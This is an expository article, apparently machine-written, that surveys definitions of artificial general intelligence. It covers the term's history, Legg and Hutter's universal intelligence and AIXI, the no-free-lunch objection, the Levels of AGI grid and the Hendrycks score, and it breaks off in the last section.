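# How artificial general intelligence is defined: general algorithm, human-level ability, learning efficiency and shared human values

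## Where the term came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of problems. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess engine, which is competent only at the task or small set of tasks it was built for. Several large companies have made AGI their goal, and in September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI may have arrived or be close. Whether that is right depends heavily on the definition. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field met some older definitions several years ago. By other definitions, today's systems still lack essential faculties.

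### From the Dartmouth proposal to "AGI"

The founders of the field took breadth for granted, so they did not need the word "general". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Their premise was that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer.

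Progress was much slower than that, and the field changed its aims. In the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream researchers gradually moved to domain-specific problems, partly because they had come to see how hard the original one was, according to the computer scientist Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). One early program, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing, as Pennachin and Goertzel note in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Narrow systems did better. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. People had once assumed that chess at that level would take general intelligence, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell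 recalls in Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025).

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. He defined the term as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples ranged from managing a mine to planning a battle, and he cared about whether the machine could replace the person. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) quote his definition in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* without the words "industrial or military", which hides how practical his concern was.

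Gubrud's phrase did not spread. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title was too provocative and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates the proposal to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, is dated either 2006 or 2007 because the hardcover came out in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright.

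Goertzel liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He was less happy with the individual words, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

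In the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel described an AGI that would solve complex problems in many domains and control itself, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". This was rather different from Gubrud's replacement worker, so the term referred to both a substitute for human labour and a kind of mind soon after it entered circulation.

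The people who then built a research community around the term did little to narrow its meaning, partly by design. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel acknowledged that one of his aims had been to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, drew around 40 researchers, and Goertzel left convinced that many AI researchers were privately interested in the subject but kept quiet to protect their reputations. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the community has held one every year since. Goertzel wanted the meetings to be neutral about how to build AGI. According to Wang, the early participants also disagreed about what AGI was, but they shared the view that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, and many regarded AGI as the original AI under a new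 name.

Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the label "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She thinks it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited aims, although some of that limited work, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

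Companies took up the term next. In August 2010, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, told an audience in San Francisco that he wanted to talk about ways of building AGI, hesitating before he said the word, according to a profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website. OpenAI later wrote AGI into its charter. Wang observes that since ChatGPT arrived, many people have treated "AGI" and "large language model" (a system that learns to predict text) as the same thing, unaware that other interpretations exist.

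### Strong AI, consciousness and superintelligence

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel means by AGI. Goertzel avoided the phrase, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" to mean something else. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defined strong AI as the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things, and weak AI as the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

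Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs one. Some critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

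If AGI is defined by ability, then whether the Chinese room argument succeeds doesn't affect what counts as AGI. The argument stipulates that the room gives the right answers, so any test of what the room can do will have the same result whether or not anything in it understands Chinese.

Consciousness is a separate question for a similar reason, and Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems would not have to be "conscious". People still connect it with AGI, however. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something else, such as whether the system has a soul. Mitchell considers self-awareness a key part of intelligence because it lets us reason about our own thinking. She said in January 2025 that ChatGPT lacked it and so had no sense of whether its statements were true. Much of what she asks for can be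 tested as an ability. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten faculties, including metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its control over them. An examiner could score metacognition without deciding whether the system experiences anything.

Superintelligence differs from AGI in degree. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that far surpasses that level across the board. Superhuman results in a few narrow domains do not qualify. In practice the boundary will probably be unclear, because current models already exceed people in many respects, and the first system to reach the human level everywhere will be well above it in many areas. Goertzel also calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

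### Generality and level of performance

Musser distinguishes a system's generality, the breadth of tasks or environments it can handle, from how well it performs each task. People tend to conflate the two. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which outdoes every human at arithmetic but is useless for anything else, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could be asked for almost anything that can be put in words.

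Generality and performance are easier to distinguish than to measure separately. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed a scale called Levels of AGI in 2023, define generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). An early language model looks fairly general if the threshold is what an unskilled adult can manage, but the same model reaches it on few tasks or none if the threshold is the work of a skilled professional. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel raise a different objection, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which is that the scale has only two settings for generality, narrow and general. They propose five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

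### Five choices

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide whether to measure what a system can do or what it can learn. One model may translate Portuguese well because its training included vast amounts of Portuguese, while another may know none and learn it from one grammar and a dictionary. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that a test score measures skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) briefly summarizes his view. Wang and Goertzel also leaned toward learning in 2007, writing that an AGI need only have the potential to solve any problem, "given proper experience". Burnell and colleagues look at what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so, though they count learning among the things it should accomplish.

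A definition must also settle which tasks count. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, is often credited with a test in which a machine enters a stranger's house and makes coffee. Most later definitions leave out such physical tasks. According to Mitchell, machines kept struggling to handle objects, so AGI came to mean cognitive tasks, and eventually whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Wang distinguishes further readings of the "G": every problem that people can solve, every problem that a computer could solve in principle, or every problem that a system can represent and at least attempt. He says that critics who take it to mean "all problems" without qualification are attacking a goal no AGI researcher has proposed.

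Most definitions also need a comparison class, the group of people the system is measured against. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human, while other definitions use a well-educated adult, a skilled professional or the best expert alive. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually acquire at school. The choice of comparison class can by itself determine whether a system counts as AGI, since a system that writes better contracts than four in five adults may write worse ones than nearly every contract lawyer.

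Once the comparison class is fixed, a definition must still set a threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the Levels of AGI, in which a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks and a "Superhuman" one exceeds everybody. A system's rating can depend heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system beats 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on the tenth. Its average is about the 91st percentile, which sounds like AGI by almost any standard, but it fails a rule that requires at least the median on every faculty. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged profile, and current systems have one.

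Finally, a definition must settle whether values count. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's alignment with human values as a propensity, something it tends to do rather than something it can do, and they leave propensities out of their measure of cognitive ability. On that approach, a thoroughly ruthless system could be an AGI. Others would not call it one. Values can also enter through the people who measure intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes a 2023 account by Attard-Frost in which intelligence is "value-dependent cognitive performance" that agents, environments and measurers produce together.

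### Measurement and the rival definitions

Researchers usually apply any of these definitions through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues would test the model and its built-in tools together, since that is how people use them, but they admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

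The main definitions now in use are these:

- Legg and Marcus Hutter measure universal intelligence, an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient, cognitively, as a well-educated adult.
- OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.
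- Chollet measures skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to its priors (what it already knows or has built in) and the experience it uses.
- Some writers hold that a system must also share human values and social beliefs before it deserves the name.

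## AGI as a general algorithm that works in any domain

On one view, a system is general if it has a single procedure that it can apply to any problem. Its current skill at chess, law or plumbing matters much less. Most people would credit a newborn with general intelligence, even though it can do very little, because of what it can later learn.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver at the RAND Corporation in 1957. The user had to describe a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and to list which moves reduced which kinds of difference between states. The program then found subgoals by means–ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If the rules did not yet allow that move, making it possible became the next subgoal.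 In the Towers of Hanoi, for example, a player must move a stack of discs to another peg without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc cannot move while others sit on top of it, so clearing them becomes the subgoal.

The procedure wasn't specific to discs, so the same code could look for proofs in logic or geometry, and in principle it could solve any problem written in the required form. In practice, the number of possible sequences of moves grows so fast that the program failed on anything much larger than a puzzle. People also had to decide in advance which states, moves and differences to describe, which is often the hard part of a real problem.

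Despite these failures, Newell and Simon proposed in 1976 that any machine able to build and manipulate structures of symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. They described such action as behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment in any real situation, "within some limits of speed and complexity" (quoted in Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007).

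### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they examined more than 70 existing definitions and condensed them into one. Under this definition, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the definition mathematically.

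In their framework, an agent acts on an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward represents the goal, whatever that may be. An examiner cannot explain a task to a rat or an unfamiliar machine but can reward it for doing well, so the agent has to discover what the task is as well as how to do it. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

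The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- Σ means a sum over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
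- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
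- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are the most debatable part. Infinitely many environments exist, so nobody can weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that we already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

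The formula ranks agents that cope with many environments above agents that excel in one. Deep Blue would play superb chess but fail nearly everywhere else, and chess carries only a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. The learner usually picks the action with the best record, but one time in ten it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, yet it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Versions that remember two rounds or plan two steps ahead score higher still. Legg and Hutter were unsure how high people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, and they thought that some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

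### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones higher probability in the same proportions as the formula. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly become less probable. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever it expects the information to bring enough reward later.

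AIXI gets the highest weighted average reward across environments, which is what universal intelligence measures, but it does not get the highest reward in every environment. It also starts with no knowledge of the world beyond its preference for simplicity. For this reason, *From AGI to ASI* argues that AIXI should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with the trained model. A specialised algorithm may well beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests, but as the set grows broader, AIXI eventually overtakes it, provided that both have had the same data.

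### Dependence on the reference machine

How long a program has to be depends on the language. Drawing a circle might take one instruction in a graphics language and a page of code in another. An environment's complexity therefore depends on the reference machine, and so does its weight. Suppose that only three environments existed, a coin game, a maze and a card game, and that two agents obtained the scores below. (Real environments would need far more than a few bits.)

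| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Complexity and weight on one machine | Complexity and weight on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Maze | 0 | 0.5 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Card game | 0 | 0.5 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | A: 0.25; B: 0.203 | A: 0.031; B: 0.203 |

On the machine that makes the coin game simple, A scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 and B scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32) = 0.203, so A is more intelligent. With the same two agents on the machine that makes the card game simple, A's score drops to 1/32, or 0.031, and B is well ahead.

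Any universal computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines increases any complexity by at most the length of that program. A few extra bits hardly matter for a string that needs a million. In the formula, however, each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight, and three bits were enough to reverse the ranking above.

B keeps the same score however the three environments are weighted because it does equally well in all of them. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of machine can alter rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

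Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. For example, a reference machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0 and every agent with a different first action scores close to 1. They also showed that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitably chosen machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

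AIXI's behaviour has the same weakness, because its initial beliefs also depend on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never receive any reward again if it breaks some arbitrary rule. AIXI then follows the rule as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing so, so it never learns that this belief is false. If the rule predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that additional exploration can ease the problem, but Leike and Hutter point out that one known remedy of this kind requires actions that the agent considers very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

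These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt looked for the machines that other machines can imitate most easily, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation program to and from some trusted machine leaves open which machine to trust. Anyone using the formula therefore has to decide what counts as simple, and that decision affects which systems are rated as intelligent.

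### Uncomputability

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that simulates each environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. AIXI also depends on the lengths of these shortest programs, so nobody can build it.

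Legg and Hutter do not think that this counts against a definition. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any significant regularity in a sequence. No one can check for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians run a finite set of tests. If the tests were the definition, a patterned sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Similarly, an examiner could test an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weight the results by the length of each environment's program.

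Progress on such tests has been modest. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an earlier test related to the measure, uses a computable kind of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. It consists of puzzles such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and it gave plausible results when people took it. Legg and Hutter object that it tests only prediction, while an intelligent agent must also act. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version of the full measure and acknowledged that building one was "not straightforward".

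Another gap in the theory is that AIXI cannot represent a world that contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the framework to agents that are part of their own environment. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. The paper also describes a link with current practice, though it calls the argument incomplete. A model that learns to predict huge amounts of varied text is, on one reading, a limited approximation of the predictor inside AIXI, and software that adds search and planning supplies some of AIXI's other parts.

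### Wang's and Goertzel's definitions

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". He had published a version of this definition by 1995. AIXI would not count as intelligent under it. AIXI lacks knowledge at the start, but it has unlimited computing power and can consider every hypothesis and every future before it acts. A real system has to act before it has considered every possibility.

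Legg and Hutter reply that a condition about limited resources is either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that if every possible machine has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, they say, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. The rat is a weak objection to Wang's definition, since both the rat and the person would satisfy his condition and he does not rate a system as more intelligent for having a smaller brain. The more powerful machine is a better counterexample because it reflects their main disagreement, which is whether to judge intelligence by a system's results, as Legg and Hutter do, or by how the system gets them, as Wang does.

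Legg and Hutter's definition differs from Wang's on whether a gigantic look-up table that stores a suitable response to every possible history would be intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that it would be if it succeeded in enough environments, however large it was. Leike and Hutter prove that a long enough table of AIXI's early moves scores almost as well as AIXI. Under Wang's definition, a look-up table would not be intelligent, because someone has already done all the adapting for it.

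Goertzel defined intelligence in 2006 as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". This sounds similar to Legg and Hutter's informal definition but puts more emphasis on complexity. Their formula gives the most weight to simple environments, so a system could score fairly well without achieving anything complex, and Goertzel's definition would exclude that system. The version Legg and Hutter quote has no formula, so it doesn't specify how many complex goals a system must achieve. They doubted that Goertzel saw a serious conflict between his definition and theirs, because he had claimed that an AI system he was developing could, given sufficient resources, do arbitrarily well on the ranking from which they derived their measure.

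### The no-free-lunch objection

A well-known mathematical result appears to show that no algorithm can be general. Bruce Edmonds used it against universal intelligence, and others have since used it against AGI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take all possible problems of a certain form and treat each as equally likely.
2. Averaged over all of them, every algorithm performs equally well. This is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.
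3. A general algorithm would have to do better than its rivals across all problems.
4. Therefore no general algorithm exists, and any algorithm that succeeds does so because it suits the particular problems it meets.

A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that all sixteen sequences of four bits are equally likely, and that the first three bits are all 0. The fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a predictor that expects the pattern to continue is right half the time, and so is one that expects it to break. Experience doesn't improve prediction here because the earlier bits carry no information about the later ones.

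The usual reply is that the opening premise is wrong because the world is not a uniform sample of possible problems. Objects persist, seasons repeat, and the same physical laws hold on different days, so an algorithm that expects regularity will beat one that does not. Legg and Hutter similarly answer Edmonds that the theorem does not apply to their formula, which does not weight environments uniformly. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that mathematics rules out a broadly successful algorithm. But the algorithm's advantage now depends on an assumption about which problems are likely, and the choice of reference machine has already shown how much such an assumption can matter.

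In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible because energy is finite. If a system divides its energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, and a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. But a learning algorithm can learn each task when it arrives, and can reuse what it learned from other tasks. The argument works better against a system that must already be good at everything.

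### Are people general?

The same question about finite systems led to a public dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

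Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but his claim was about what the architecture could learn in principle, "given enough time and memory (and data)". In that sense, he argued, brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

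Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues respond that idealised abilities are irrelevant. With limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and we feel general because we cannot perceive the rest. Another weakness of Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is that an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. The difficult part is finding the right program, so his claim about learning is much stronger than the comparison with a Turing machine can support.

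Both men accept that real brains specialise, but they disagree about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn without practical limits or what it can learn within them. Hassabis also did not think a general architecture was enough for AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

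Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they cannot. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills, which makes the proposal similar to Chollet's. They chose this goal because they think a good definition must be feasible, consistent and measurable. In their view, definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call a limited range of skills "general".

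Some researchers expect specialized AI systems to handle most tasks. Training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because it was designed for that one problem. These researchers doubt that a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will match a specialized system at either task.

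That part of the argument looks weaker after the results of 2026. *From AGI to ASI* lists recent feats of frontier AI models, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The companies behind these models did not need a separate field of AI for each feat. AlphaFold remains a good example of what a specialized system can do, but broadly trained models can also perform at a very high level.

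Goldfeder and colleagues leave the meaning of "useful" for others to debate, so their definition leaves open which tasks outside human ability count. Their measure, speed, also needs a starting point, because a system that already knows Spanish will learn Portuguese faster than one that knows no language. And although they reject the word "general", a system that could adapt to beat people at every human task would be general by most people's standards.

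### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the statement "this system is AGI" is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. A system counts as AGI only relative to these choices. Majumdar then lists nine conditions, including success on most tasks, quick adaptation, transfer from earlier tasks to new ones, and the ability to combine skills.

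His first theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. But people who call a system general don't have a world with only one task in mind. The theorem leaves open whether a system could be AGI under one broad, realistic distribution and not under another, which is what matters in practice.

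Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from counting as AGI. He changes the distribution by mixing in a task that the system fails. But his definition tolerates some failures, so the proof works only if the added task's share of the distribution exceeds that tolerance. If a system may fail 5% of the time, the added task must make up more than 5%. A smaller share would be enough only if the system already failed almost 5% of the time.

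Finally, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can certify AGI in general and that a system cannot certify itself. Under the theorem, no program can take the code of any other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has some given property. But the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents must keep within a fixed budget, so an examiner could run them to the end on any given task. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program, so people can still gather good evidence about a particular one.

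His basic point holds despite these problems, and it also applies to universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter do specify a distribution, which covers all computable environments and gives more weight to simple ones. *From AGI to ASI* considers limiting the tasks to those "of current and future human interest", but warns that a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. It is therefore hard for a definition to have both the mathematical guarantees and a set of tasks that people care about.

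### The case that language models were already general in 2023

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in a Noema magazine essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the leading language models already qualified as AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow, unreliable and later far surpassed, but that historians still recognise as a general-purpose electronic computer. Earlier AI systems did one job each, whereas the new models could discuss almost any topic, perform tasks they had not been specifically trained for, work in many languages and, in some cases, handle images as well as text. They could also pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the models' many mistakes showed limits in performance but did not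 make the models narrow.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the essay as a sign of how confused the term has become, but it is more coherent than they suggest if generality and performance are separate. Explaining where the models' breadth came from is harder. Majumdar attributes it to the mixture of prompts and tests that people produce. A model trained on text about nearly everything may look general without being able to learn much that is new. Learning from examples in the prompt is better evidence of a general method, because the model has to infer the task from the examples. That ability had limits in 2023, and *From AGI to ASI* still lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the weaknesses of current models.

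## AGI as human-level ability across cognitive domains

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the language models of 2023 general because they could attempt many kinds of task. A month later, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replied that breadth was not enough because a model must also perform well, and one that can write code but often gets it wrong does not yet do so. A definition that includes performance needs a standard, and most researchers use human performance. Legg informally defines AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’ But no one can agree*, asks which things and which people are meant.

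### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, compared nine earlier definitions and derived six principles from them. They think a definition of AGI should:

- concern what a system can do, and leave open how it does it;
- cover both generality and performance;
- include cognitive tasks and the ability to learn new skills, but not require physical tasks;
- ask whether a system could do a task, even if nobody has put it to work;
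- use tasks that people value in real life;
- mark stages on the way to AGI as well as an endpoint.

Their grid has two columns, narrow and general, and six levels of performance. The examples are their own placements from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
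| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

An examiner would rate a general system by comparing it on each task with adults who have the relevant skill, then finding the highest level it reaches on most tasks. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI.

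The words "skilled adults" make the standard much harder to meet, because the comparison group changes with the task, from lawyers to translators to chemists, and no single person matches the median of the relevant group on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI would therefore be more versatile than any individual human. Morris and colleagues still think this level best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, but they place OpenAI's definition, which concerns paid work, two levels higher.

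The grid provides terms for describing AI systems, but Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark for placing systems in it. They based their own placements on published descriptions and their experience of the systems. They also did not define "most tasks", though they expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people are not consistently good at everything either. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because testers need to find only several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Morris and colleagues wanted testers to keep adding new tasks for this purpose.

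### The Hendrycks score

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers debated general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human intelligence tests. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) based their definition on that research. They define AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult.

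Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. For more than a century, researchers have given people large collections of mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people do well. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another, but may be poor at rotating shapes in their head. The theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

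Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10 points. A system that earns all 100 is an AGI.

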